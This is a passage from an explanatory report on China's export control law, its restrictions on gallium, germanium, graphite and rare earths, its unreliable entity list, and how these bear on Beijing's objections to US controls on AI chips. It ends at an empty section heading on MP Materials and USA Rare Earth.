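# China's export controls and critical-mineral restrictions, and what they show about its objections to controls on AI hardware

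## Export controls, critical minerals and AI chips: the background

An export control is a rule that bans the export of certain goods, software or know-how, or requires a government licence for it. The United States and China both have large export control systems, and each now directs much of its system at the other. The United States limits Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, while China limits foreign access to critical minerals, which are raw materials that industry and the military need and few countries supply. Critical minerals include gallium, germanium, graphite and the rare earth elements, several of which chipmakers need.

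Chinese officials nonetheless condemn the American controls as illegitimate. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which issues China's own export licences, accused Washington of having "abused export controls" and of disrupting the world's semiconductor supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson calling the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for a state's regulation of conduct outside its borders. MOFCOM had made much the same charge in June, according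 to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

MOFCOM has meanwhile been extending its own licensing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, found in its 2026 survey of critical minerals that the number of mineral tariff codes under Chinese export control had tripled since 2023. This expansion is in tension with China's complaints about export controls but does not flatly contradict them, because Chinese officials object to the abuse of controls and have never renounced controls themselves. Whether the two are consistent depends largely on what those officials count as abuse.

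### How an export control works

A government publishes a list of controlled items, described by their technical properties. Each item on the American list has a code, such as 3A001 for certain electronic components. Many entries are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter must check whether its product matches an entry and, if so, whether the rule applies to the destination country. An unlisted product can still need a licence if the buyer is a restricted company or if the exporter knows of a forbidden use, such as a missile programme.

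The exporter then applies for a licence, stating the goods, the end user (who will finally use them) and the end use (what for). Officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also delay a decision, which can hold up production even if no licence is refused. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that American chipmakers waiting for Chinese licences for scandium, a rare earth metal, asked Washington for help in early 2026.

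After shipment, officials may conduct an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a check in June 2025, when American agents and Singaporean police inspected the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Penalties for violations include fines and prison. The US government can also issue a denial order, which is a bigger threat to many firms because it shuts them out of trade in American goods.

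All this covers goods that leave the country's own ports. Two American rules reach further.

The de minimis rule applies American export controls to a foreign-made product when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Suppose a German firm sells a Chinese customer a machine for $1 million, and $300,000 of that is American parts that would need a licence for export to China. The American share is 30 percent, so the German firm needs an American licence, which it would not need if those parts were worth $200,000.

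The foreign direct product rule applies American controls to foreign-made products if they were made using American technology, regardless of what they contain. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied this rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A chip that a Taiwanese factory made for Huawei with American software or equipment then needed an American licence, even if it contained no American parts. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so Huawei lost access to nearly all of these factories. MOFCOM announced its own versions of both rules, for rare earths, in October 2025.

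### Controls on AI hardware

Hardware-based controls limit AI through chips, and there are two quite different kinds. Chip export controls are rules on who may buy, receive or rent advanced chips and the machines that make them. On-chip controls are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report its location, check a licence or limit its use after sale. Some proposals come close to combining the two, such as a Senate bill, mentioned by ABC News, that would call on the Commerce Department to track AI chips to catch diversion.

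Chinese officials object to chip export controls on grounds of trade and jurisdiction. They argue that Washington stretches the idea of national security, interferes in business between third parties and damages supply chains. They object to on-chip controls on security grounds, because a chip that a foreign party can locate or disable is a weakness in any system that runs on it. China's own conduct as an exporter may undercut its trade argument without affecting its security argument.

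The American chip controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, had modified to stay within the rules, and in December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips rely on. President Biden's last step was a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May before it came into operation. In April the Trump administration had also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but by August it had agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of the stronger H200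 for a 25 percent cut. BIS added a more flexible licence policy for such sales to its rules in January 2026, but the most advanced chips remain barred. The November 2026 rule deals with the renting of chips. It requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China and other restricted countries to identify their end users, and it requires exporters to obtain licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

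### Where the minerals enter

The minerals at issue here are used in the lasers, power circuits and optical fiber that surround an AI training processor, and in the machines that make the chip. The processor itself is mostly silicon, which is not one of these minerals.

Gallium is a soft metal that refiners extract as a by-product when they process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Combined with arsenic or nitrogen, it forms semiconductors that handle light and high power better than silicon. Integrated circuits account for 73 percent of American gallium consumption and light-based devices such as laser diodes for 26 percent, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) fact sheet (Schnebele, 2026). Uses for the circuits include high-performance computers, telecoms equipment and defence systems. The IEA estimated that data centres alone could use more than a tenth of current gallium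 supply by 2030, as Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan's electricity usage by 2030* (2025) reported.

Germanium comes mostly from zinc processing and coal. Its main use is in fibre-optic glass for data and telecoms networks. S&P Global (2026) puts that use at 142 tonnes in 2026, compared with world demand for germanium of about 343 tonnes in 2025. The IEA sees few substitutes for germanium in high-performance fibre. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) notes that some chip factories also use germane, a gas made from germanium.

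Graphite, a form of carbon, has the loosest connection to AI. Stewart (2026), in *Graphite (Natural)*, lists batteries, brake linings, lubricants, heat-resistant bricks and steelmaking among its uses, but not chipmaking. Data centres use it mainly in batteries, whose minerals the IEA counts among the materials needed to build them. A control on graphite therefore affects carmakers much more than chipmakers.

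The rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine. The heavy rare earths include terbium, dysprosium, lutetium and usually yttrium. Chinese regulators also refer to medium rare earths, such as samarium and gadolinium. Magnets make up about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Terbium and dysprosium help those magnets withstand heat, according to S&P Global. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, contain magnets with dysprosium, and yttrium oxide protects the parts of chipmaking tools exposed to plasma and high temperatures, according to Sourceability's *Rare earth supply constraints tighten as new export controls pass*. Scandium is used in components for 5G phones and base stations.

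The harm a shortage would do to chipmakers is harder to establish, since most of the public evidence comes from parts distributors and people in the industry. In DZRH's *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread*, one unnamed source rated the severity of the yttrium shortage "9 out of 10". Richard Thurston, head of Great Lakes Semiconductor, told the same outlet that he expected slower production and higher costs but thought immediate shutdowns unlikely. Thurston's account seems more useful because he specifies the likely damage.

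### China's share, and why refining matters more than ore

China's hold on supply is better documented. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, gives the IEA's latest figures for graphite and rare earths. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) gives ore tonnages. The exception is germanium, for which Tolcin names China as the leading producer but finds the global data limited and hard to verify. Business Standard (2025) cites a report that gives China more than 75 percent of refining capacity.

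| Mineral | China's share of mining | China's share of refining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | By-product of other ores | 99% of primary output, 2025 | Schnebele |
| Germanium | By-product of other ores | Over 75% of capacity | Business Standard |
| Graphite | 82% (natural), 2025 | 94% (battery-grade), 2025 | Stewart; BOFIT |
| Rare earths, IEA figures | 59%, 2025 | 84% (magnet elements), 2025 | BOFIT |
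| Rare earths, USGS tonnages | About 69%, 2025 | No figure | Johnston |

The two mining figures for rare earths probably cover different sets of elements. The IEA's 2024 figure of 60 percent covered only the four elements used in magnets, whereas the USGS counts nearly all rare earths.

A country that mines rare earths but can't refine them still depends on countries that can. American mines produced an estimated 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, more than any country except China, but the United States still relied on imports for 67 percent of the rare earth compounds and metals it consumed. Johnston (2026) found in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that it relied on imports for all of its heavy rare earths, and that all the terbium, holmium and lutetium it imported in 2021–24 came from China.

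The hardest step in making rare-earth magnets is separating the elements. Miners first crush and concentrate the ore, which is ordinary work. A separation plant must then split the mixture into individual oxides, which is difficult because the elements are chemically so similar. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, then alloy, then magnets. China's share rises with each stage. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets. Its share of refining fell to 84 percent in 2025 as American projects started up and Malaysia increased output.

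Gallium is an even clearer example because its raw material is everywhere. Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, but a refinery recovers it only if the owner has installed the equipment, and an owner in the aluminium business has little reason to respond to the gallium price. Chinese plants could already produce 1.6 million kilograms a year, nearly twice what the world made in 2025, which must discourage newcomers. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found the same pattern across China's mineral industry, with shares of world production far above its shares of world reserves.

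Closing the gap will take time as well as money. The IEA estimates that refining projects outside the dominant country cost 20 to more than 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Equipment is also scarce. For one process that improves magnet performance, only one supplier outside China makes the machines, and they reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Existing and announced refineries outside China could handle about two-thirds of the rare earths that mines there should yield by 2035, and planned magnet factories could handle only a third. Without more refineries and magnet factories, much of the ore from new mines would still go to Chinese plants.

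### Supply-chain leverage

Supply-chain leverage is the power to influence another state by restricting something it needs and cannot quickly get elsewhere. A material can provide this leverage even when buyers spend little on it. The United States imported only about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add just 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, but a manufacturer cannot finish the car without its rare earth magnets.

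The standard theory of such power is "weaponized interdependence", a term coined by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic in global economic networks, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Their main cases were the bank messaging system SWIFT and the internet. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as exploiting one's position in a network for a bargaining advantage.

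American chip controls fit the theory well. Advanced chipmaking depends on a few firms that need American tools, the foreign direct product rule turns that need into a chokepoint, and customer checks let Washington see who is using the chips. China's mineral controls fit less well. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from plain dependence on a foreign supplier, and they doubt that their argument covers commodities with many sellers. Gallium has one dominant seller, so that doubt does not apply, but buying it from China still looks like plain dependence, repeated across many customers. Rare earth refining is more like a hub, because China refines 91 percent of the magnet elements but mines 60 percent, so it must be processing a lot of ore from other countries.

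This kind of leverage also weakens with use. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers together cut the country's rare earth demand by 30 percent. The IEA estimates that about $60 billion over ten years would build enough capacity outside China to meet the rest of the world's demand for magnet rare earths. Each new restriction gives buyers another reason to invest in that capacity, so restrictions work best over months or a few years.

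Farrell and Newman also argue that controlling a hub is of little use to a state that lacks the laws and agencies to exploit it. In 2019, they listed the United States and the European Union as the main powers able to do so, with China "increasingly" joining them. China already had the mineral refineries by then, but it did not pass its first comprehensive export control law until 2020.

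## The Export Control Law of 2020

Before 2020, China controlled sensitive exports mainly through six regulations from the late 1990s on nuclear goods, chemicals, missiles and other items. It had issued them largely to meet its non-proliferation commitments, according to China Justice Observer's *China's First Export Control Law* (2020). Rare earths fell outside that system, and China restricted them with trade measures, mainly annual export quotas and export taxes.

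### The quotas and the 2010 stoppage

China's export quota for 2010 was just over 30,000 tons of rare earth oxide, 40 percent less than the year before, according to Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. That September, a Chinese trawler rammed two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain, and Premier Wen Jiabao threatened unspecified action unless Japan released him. Traders then reported that rare earths bound for Japan were not leaving Chinese ports. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012). Japan got 82 percent of its rare earths directly from China that year, so it had few alternatives.

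The Chinese government denied that there was an embargo. Shipments to Japan might have fallen even without one, because exporters had nearly used up the year's quota. Japanese officials also played the matter down at first, saying that shipping delays are common.

The evidence for a deliberate stoppage is stronger. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Asahi, in which a rare earth executive based in China said customs officials had ordered exports to stop until September 29. In a Japanese government survey of the industry late that month, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles, and respondents agreed that the problems had grown after September 21. A nearly exhausted quota could explain a shortage, but it would not easily explain a sudden change in customs practice or an order with an end date. It remains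 unclear who gave the order and how senior they were.

Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) noted that Japan had little to challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO) because Beijing neither acknowledged nor documented an embargo. But denying a restriction makes it hard for the exporting state to defend, adjust or bargain over it.

### Conservation and national security at the WTO

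The quotas and taxes were public, and the United States challenged them in March 2012, along with Chinese restrictions on tungsten and molybdenum. The European Union and Japan brought parallel cases. China had just lost a similar dispute over other raw materials. WTO members adopted the final ruling in that dispute in February 2012, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group.

The WTO's main treaty on goods, the GATT, generally forbids export quotas. Article XX(g) makes an exception for measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, provided the government also restricts production or consumption at home. China used this exception to defend its quotas and defended its export taxes as environmental protection. A WTO panel rejected both defences in March 2014 and the Appellate Body upheld the result in August, according to *Measures Related to the Exportation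 of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative. China agreed to comply by May 2, 2015.

The reasoning on the quotas explains why a different justification became attractive. According to InforMEA's *China — Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum* (2014), the Appellate Body agreed that the panel should look mainly at the quotas' design and structure rather than their market effects. It did not require China to spread the burden evenly between foreign and domestic users. But an export quota is an odd way to conserve ore, because it limits exports rather than mining and leaves domestic manufacturers whatever foreigners can't buy.

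A government would defend a national security control under Article XXI of the GATT instead. That article lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations" and trade that supplies a military. The phrase "which it considers" gives the government much of the judgment that Article XX leaves to the tribunal. China would not have to show that it was limiting its own consumption, and favouring domestic users would not by itself defeat the defence.

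In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that it could review whether a government invoking Article XXI faced an emergency and was acting in good faith. But the United States has long maintained that each government decides such questions for itself, so an American complaint against a Chinese security control would contradict Washington's own position. A losing government can also stall a case by appealing, because the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019. Licensing exports on security grounds therefore carried much less legal risk for China than quotas had, even though both could cover the same minerals.

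### From the 2017 draft to the 2020 law

MOFCOM published a draft of the law in June 2017. The existing rules had weak legal authority, the newest dated from 2007, and officials lacked the powers to enforce them, according to the ministry's drafting notes as summarized in Covington's *China Releases Draft Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2017).

Parts of this draft would have made the security justification harder to defend. *輸出管理法（公開草案）に関するパブリックコメント公開募集の通知* (2017), a Japanese translation of a notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, includes the drafting notes, which list protecting scarce strategic resources among the law's purposes. Draft Article 16 would have required officials to consider the effect on trade and industrial competitiveness when drawing up the control list. A foreign government could have cited both passages as evidence that China was continuing its old quota policy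 under a new name.

The legislature took up the bill in December 2019, reviewed it again in June 2020 and adopted it on October 17, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law took effect on December 1. It left out the references to competitiveness, as well as market availability, which the draft had listed among the factors for deciding on a licence.

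The final text was wider in another respect. The National People's Congress's June 2020 draft, *出口管制法（草案二次审议稿）征求意见* (2020), extended controls to other items related to non-proliferation and national security, in that order. The final Article 2 put national security first and added the national "interest". That term is much broader than the GATT's "essential security interests", and a control based on it alone would be harder to defend at the WTO.

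The law appeared partly designed to counter American controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The timing supports this, since Washington tightened the foreign direct product rule against Huawei between the second draft and the final vote. But MOFCOM had begun work on the law years earlier, and its complaint about outdated regulations was reasonable.

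### What the law covers

China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020) reproduces the legislature's English translation. Article 2 covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items and any other goods, technologies or services related to national security and interests or to international obligations, as well as technical data about them.

The law defines "export" as either the movement of an item out of China or the transfer of a controlled item by a Chinese person or company to a foreign one, wherever it happens. A Chinese firm that sells a controlled metal to a Dutch buyer from a warehouse in Rotterdam could need a Chinese licence. American law also treats some transfers to foreigners inside the United States as exports, but generally only transfers of technology or source code. *China's New Export Control Law* (Zhao, Kang and Yin, 2020) points out that the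 Chinese rule applies to all controlled items.

Officials normally control an item by adding it to the published control list under Article 9. The same article lets them impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), or of the State Council and the Central Military Commission. When the period ends, officials must drop the control, extend it or move the item to the permanent list. The law did not limit the number of extensions, but the State Council later limited them to two, so a temporary control can last up to six years.

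The third way is the catch-all clause in Article 12. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted product if it knows or should know, or if officials notify it, that the product could endanger China's national security or interest, help to make weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. Officials can use these notices to impose a licence requirement on a particular company without announcing a new control. The United States has the same power, and used it in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before publishing the general rule.

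Article 10 goes beyond licensing by allowing officials, with high-level approval, to ban the export of a controlled item altogether or to a particular country, organization or person.

China also restricts technology exports through a separate catalogue, which it revised in August 2020 to include some AI techniques. A new draft revision covers technologies for designing some kinds of AI chip, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

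### End users, inspections and delay

Articles 15 and 16 require an exporter to submit a certificate naming the end user and end use, and require the end user to promise not to change the use or pass the item on without the Chinese government's consent. Article 17 provides for inspections, which can include visits to foreign premises, but Zhao and colleagues thought that China would need agreements with other governments to make those visits.

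Article 18 gives the authorities a simpler means of pressure, which is a control list of foreign importers and end users. They can list companies that break the end-use rules, may endanger China's national security or interest, or use controlled items for terrorism. Chinese exporters may not sell controlled items to listed companies without special permission. An exporter that sells 1 million yuan of these items to a listed company without permission faces a fine of 10 million to 20 million yuan.

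The State Council set out detailed rules under the law in its regulations on dual-use items, which took effect on December 1, 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2026). The regulations added a watch list for foreign companies that fail to cooperate with end-use checks. Exporters can still supply companies on the list, but they must submit a risk assessment and can't use the general licences that cover repeated shipments.

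MOFCOM has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an ordinary application. This excludes time officials spend consulting experts or inspecting a buyer, and there is no limit for watch-listed buyers or for exports that need State Council approval. A foreign manufacturer waiting for a shipment may therefore be unable to tell a slow review from a deliberate delay.

The regulations treat foreign governments' inspections in China differently. Under Article 38, a Chinese company that receives a foreign government's request for an export control visit must report it immediately and may not agree without MOFCOM's consent. The fine for agreeing without consent can reach 3 million yuan. If American officials asked a data centre in Shenzhen to show that its Nvidia chips were still there, the operator would need MOFCOM's consent before agreeing. China thus accepts that an exporting state may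 want to check what happens to its goods abroad, but insists on controlling any such check on its own territory. Inspections remain possible where both governments have agreed to them.

### Foreign companies and foreign-made goods

Article 44 makes organizations and individuals outside China liable if they break the law's export control rules and in doing so endanger China's national security and interests or obstruct its non-proliferation obligations. The article sets no specific penalty. China would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign firm with no Chinese assets, so the more credible threat is probably being placed on the control list, which could cut the firm off from Chinese materials.

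Article 45 applies the law to "re-export", which usually means shipping an item from one foreign country to another. Zhao and colleagues noted that the law did not define the term. It was therefore unclear how far Chinese controls still applied to an item after its first sale, and whether they covered products that foreign factories made from it.

The 2017 draft had been clearer. Its Article 64 contained a de minimis rule for controlled Chinese content, with the percentage left for the government to set later. The rule closely resembled the American one, but the legislature left it out of the 2020 law. The public drafts do not show why. One possible explanation is that such a rule would have been awkward while Beijing was denouncing American "long-arm jurisdiction" over Huawei.

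The omission turned out to matter little. MOFCOM published a draft of the dual-use regulations in April 2022, according to JETRO's *「両用品目輸出管理条例（意見募集稿）」の概要* (2022), and Article 49 of the final version gave the ministry a broader power than the 2017 draft had proposed. MOFCOM may require foreign companies to follow Chinese rules when they transfer any of three kinds of item to countries, companies or people that it specifies:

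- foreign-made dual-use items that contain specified Chinese dual-use items
- foreign-made dual-use items produced with specified Chinese technology or other dual-use items
- specified dual-use items that come from China in the first place.

The first category works like a de minimis rule, except that Article 49 sets no percentage threshold, so MOFCOM can choose one or do without. The second is China's counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. If a Korean factory made a dual-use component with Chinese terbium and sold it to an American defence company, MOFCOM could require the Korean firm to get a Chinese licence, provided it had specified both the terbium and the buyer.

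Article 49 allows MOFCOM to impose duties on foreign companies, but it creates none until MOFCOM announces them. The American de minimis rule, by contrast, applies all the time. MOFCOM's sweeping rare earth rules of October 2025 may have been a response to events, but China had established a legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods a year earlier, when the State Council issued the regulations in September 2024.

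### Article 48 and the meaning of "abuse"

Article 48 is the law's retaliation clause. If a country or region endangers China's national security or interest "by abusing export control measures", China "may take counter measures" against it "according to the actual circumstances". The article does not define abuse, set out a procedure for establishing it, list the permitted measures or set a date by which they must end.

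The translations differ on an important word. The official English version has "counter measures", the Congressional Research Service has "reciprocal measures", and China Justice Observer's commentary has "equivalent measures". The Chinese term, *duideng*, suggests equality or matching, so the last two are closer. A duty to match the original measure could rule out a much larger response. But the clause also requires officials to consider the actual circumstances, so they decide what counts as a match. A ban on gallium is not obviously equivalent to a ban on AI chips, and the law provides no method for comparing them.

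Article 9 of the 2017 draft, in the *Circular of the Ministry of Commerce on Seeking Comments on the Export Control Law* (2017), allowed China to take "corresponding measures" against any country that applied discriminatory export controls to it. Foreign business groups objected, and the South China Morning Post noted that neither American nor European export control law contained such a principle. Both drafts that went before the legislature left the clause out. It returned only in the final text, after Washington had tightened its controls on Huawei again.

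The trigger had also changed from discrimination to abuse. A third party could at least look for discrimination by checking whether a country treats China differently from others, but abuse is a judgment about whether a control is legitimate, and Article 48 leaves that judgment to China. Chinese officials can therefore condemn American chip controls as abuse while treating their own as normal regulation, without contradicting their law. But this position gives other governments no standard for distinguishing abuse from normal regulation. MOFCOM used the language of Article 48 when it accused Washington of abusing export controls in November 2026, although such statements do not necessarily mean that China is about to invoke the article.

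Most of the law's powers do not depend on foreign conduct. MOFCOM can list a mineral under Article 9, or ban its export to one country under Article 10, by citing China's own security and interests. It has used this ordinary licensing system for gallium, graphite and rare earths. Article 48 mainly adds an open statement that export controls can also serve as retaliation.

### Xi Jinping's speech of April 2020

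President Xi Jinping had discussed supply-chain leverage six months before the law passed, in a speech on April 10, 2020 to the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, a senior Communist Party body on economic policy. The coronavirus pandemic had exposed weaknesses in China's supply chains. In *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, Xi (2020) proposed two ways to address these weaknesses.

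Xi wanted to make China less dependent on others, with at least one alternative source for every important product and a domestic supply system that could keep running in an extreme situation. He also wanted to make foreigners more dependent on China. Chinese industry should develop "assassin's mace" technologies, which give a decisive advantage over a stronger opponent, and "tighten international production chains' dependence on China". This would give the country a powerful means of retaliation and deterrence.

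What it would deter depends on the translation. In the English version that CSIS, an American think tank, publishes beside the Chinese text, the deterrent is "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", so China would be the one cutting off supplies. The Chinese sentence more naturally means an ability to counter and deter foreigners who deliberately cut off supplies to China. The two readings differ on who Xi imagined moving first. In either case, the threat works only if foreigners believe that China might withhold something they need.

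Later in the same speech, Xi called for China to "resolutely oppose the politicization and weaponization of production and supply chains". He described these chains as a global public good and wanted trade negotiators to seek international rules against interference by "non-economic factors".

This plan seems contradictory, because making other countries dependent in order to deter them is itself a non-economic use of trade. It also gives China more than protection, since a country that reduces its own dependence while increasing everyone else's can cut others off with little harm to itself. If China only wanted to survive a foreign embargo, it could get much of the protection it needs from alternative suppliers and domestic production.

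Xi can also be read as describing ordinary deterrence. States often prepare to retaliate with weapons whose first use they condemn. China, for example, has nuclear weapons and a policy of never using them first. If "weaponization" means starting a supply cut-off, Xi could oppose it and still want the means to answer one. The danger of a cut-off was real, since by April 2020 Huawei had been under American export restrictions for almost a year. Article 48 likewise permits retaliation only after another country's abuse.

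The speech is better read as being about deterrence. In the Chinese text, Xi linked the capability to foreign cut-offs and did not propose that China start one. He did not mention rare earths as a source of leverage. The industries he named were high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment, and he mentioned minerals only as something China buys abroad. The speech is therefore weak evidence that Beijing was already planning its mineral controls.

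But if China's restrictions are meant to deter, they should follow foreign restrictions on supplies to China, be somewhat related to them in size, and ease when they ease. The 2010 stoppage would not fit this pattern, because Japan had detained a ship's captain and had not cut off any supplies. That was a decade before the speech and under a different leader, so the controls China has imposed since 2023 are a fairer test.

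## The unreliable entity list and the 2026 rules against foreign jurisdiction

The Export Control Law gave officials power over goods leaving China, but it did little for Chinese companies whose foreign suppliers had stopped selling to them. Huawei had been in that position since May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that can receive American goods and technology only under licence. On May 31, about two weeks later, MOFCOM said it would draw up an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that cut off Chinese firms for non-commercial reasons. WilmerHale's *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020) describes the plan as a countermeasure to American enforcement against Chinese companies, Huawei in particular. In June 2019 Chinese officials reportedly warned Microsoft, Dell, Samsung and the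 memory chip maker SK Hynix that companies helping to carry out American sanctions could be put on the list.

When officials published the rules in September 2020, a department head at MOFCOM (2020) denied that the list was a response to American action against Huawei, WeChat and TikTok, and said that it targeted no particular country. This is hard to reconcile with the timing in 2019, and nearly every company listed since has been American.

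### Getting on the list, and off it

Under MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), China can list a foreign company, organization or individual for endangering its sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list one for breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company, or discriminating against it, in a way that violates "normal market transaction principles" and seriously damages the company. The rules make no exception for a supplier that drops a Chinese customer because American law requires it to. Within days, Tang (2020) warned in *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List* that companies bound by foreign sanctions and export controls would face new dilemmas in China.

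A committee of government departments, with its office at MOFCOM, decides whom to list. It can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, and the company may defend itself. It can also skip the investigation if it considers the facts clear. The committee can restrict or ban a listed company's trade with China and its investment there, refuse entry to its staff, cancel their work permits, impose a fine or take "other necessary measures".

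The committee may instead set a deadline for the company to change its conduct, and the penalties don't apply until the deadline passes. If the company complies in time and undoes the consequences of its actions, the committee must remove it from the list. Otherwise the committee decides whether to remove it, and the rules provide no appeal to a court. Chinese firms that need to keep trading with a listed company can apply for permission.

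China's unreliable entity list is broader than the American Entity List. It can shut a company out of the Chinese market altogether, and it covers ordinary goods such as clothing. The American list restricts what others may send to a listed company, but does not itself stop that company from selling to Americans or investing in the United States. China's closest equivalent to the American list is its control list.

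| List | Who goes on it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| American Entity List | Foreign parties that officials consider a threat to US security or foreign policy interests | Suppliers need a licence to send them goods under American export controls |
| Unreliable entity list (China) | Foreign parties that endanger China's interests, cut off Chinese firms or discriminate against them | Can ban all trade with China, investment and entry |
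| Control list (China) | Foreign buyers that break end-use rules or may endanger China's security or interests | No Chinese dual-use items without special permission |
| Watch list (China) | Foreign buyers that fail to cooperate with end-use checks | Closer review of each dual-use shipment |

### The listings since 2023

MOFCOM listed nobody until February 16, 2023, when it named Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense over arms sales to Taiwan. It added three more American arms makers in May 2024. By October 9, 2025, the list had 72 names, 67 of them added that year. Most were defence companies, and the usual stated reason was selling arms to Taiwan or cooperating with its military. Arms makers are an odd target for a list designed to punish suppliers that abandon Chinese customers, because American law had long barred them from selling weapons to China. For the same reason, most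 of them probably lost little business to the bans.

The listings of PVH and Illumina on February 4, 2025 were closer to the list's original purpose. MOFCOM accused PVH, which owns the Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger clothing brands, and Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, of breaking off normal transactions with Chinese companies and discriminating against them. It announced the listings on the day a new American tariff on Chinese goods took effect, so many observers took them as retaliation. But MOFCOM had been investigating PVH since September 2024 over an alleged boycott of cotton from Xinjiang, the region where the United States accuses China of using forced labour. The tariff therefore explains the timing of PVH's listing better than it explains the accusation. MOFCOM had announced no such investigation of Illumina, so the case for retaliation is stronger there.

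The October 9, 2025 batch had 14 names, mainly American defence and intelligence firms and companies linked to Taiwan's defence sector, according to Crowell & Moring (2025). MOFCOM banned them from trading with China or making new investments there. It also prohibited people and organizations in China from giving them data or information.

One of the 14 was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. The ban on information could matter more to such a firm than the ban on trade. In 2024 TechInsights found a component made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. MOFCOM accused members of the group of cooperating militarily with Taiwan, making malicious remarks about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies.

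No leading chipmaker or maker of chipmaking machines is among the 72. Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML have refused sales to Chinese customers because of government export controls, which is close to the conduct that MOFCOM threatened to punish in 2019. China has probably spared them because its companies still want to buy whatever these firms can sell, so a trade ban would make its shortage worse. The list has therefore done little to deter companies from obeying American chip controls.

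MOFCOM has also used listings in its talks with Washington. It ended its measures against six companies in August 2025 and ten more that November. It has repeatedly suspended the measures against another 11, which it listed in April 2025. The latest suspension runs for two months from November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). A ministry spokesperson attributed that extension to the latest round of trade talks and did not mention any change in the companies' behaviour. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported an identical extension for 16 American companies on the control list. These companies' access to China now depends mostly on relations between the two governments.

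### MP Materials and USA Rare Earth

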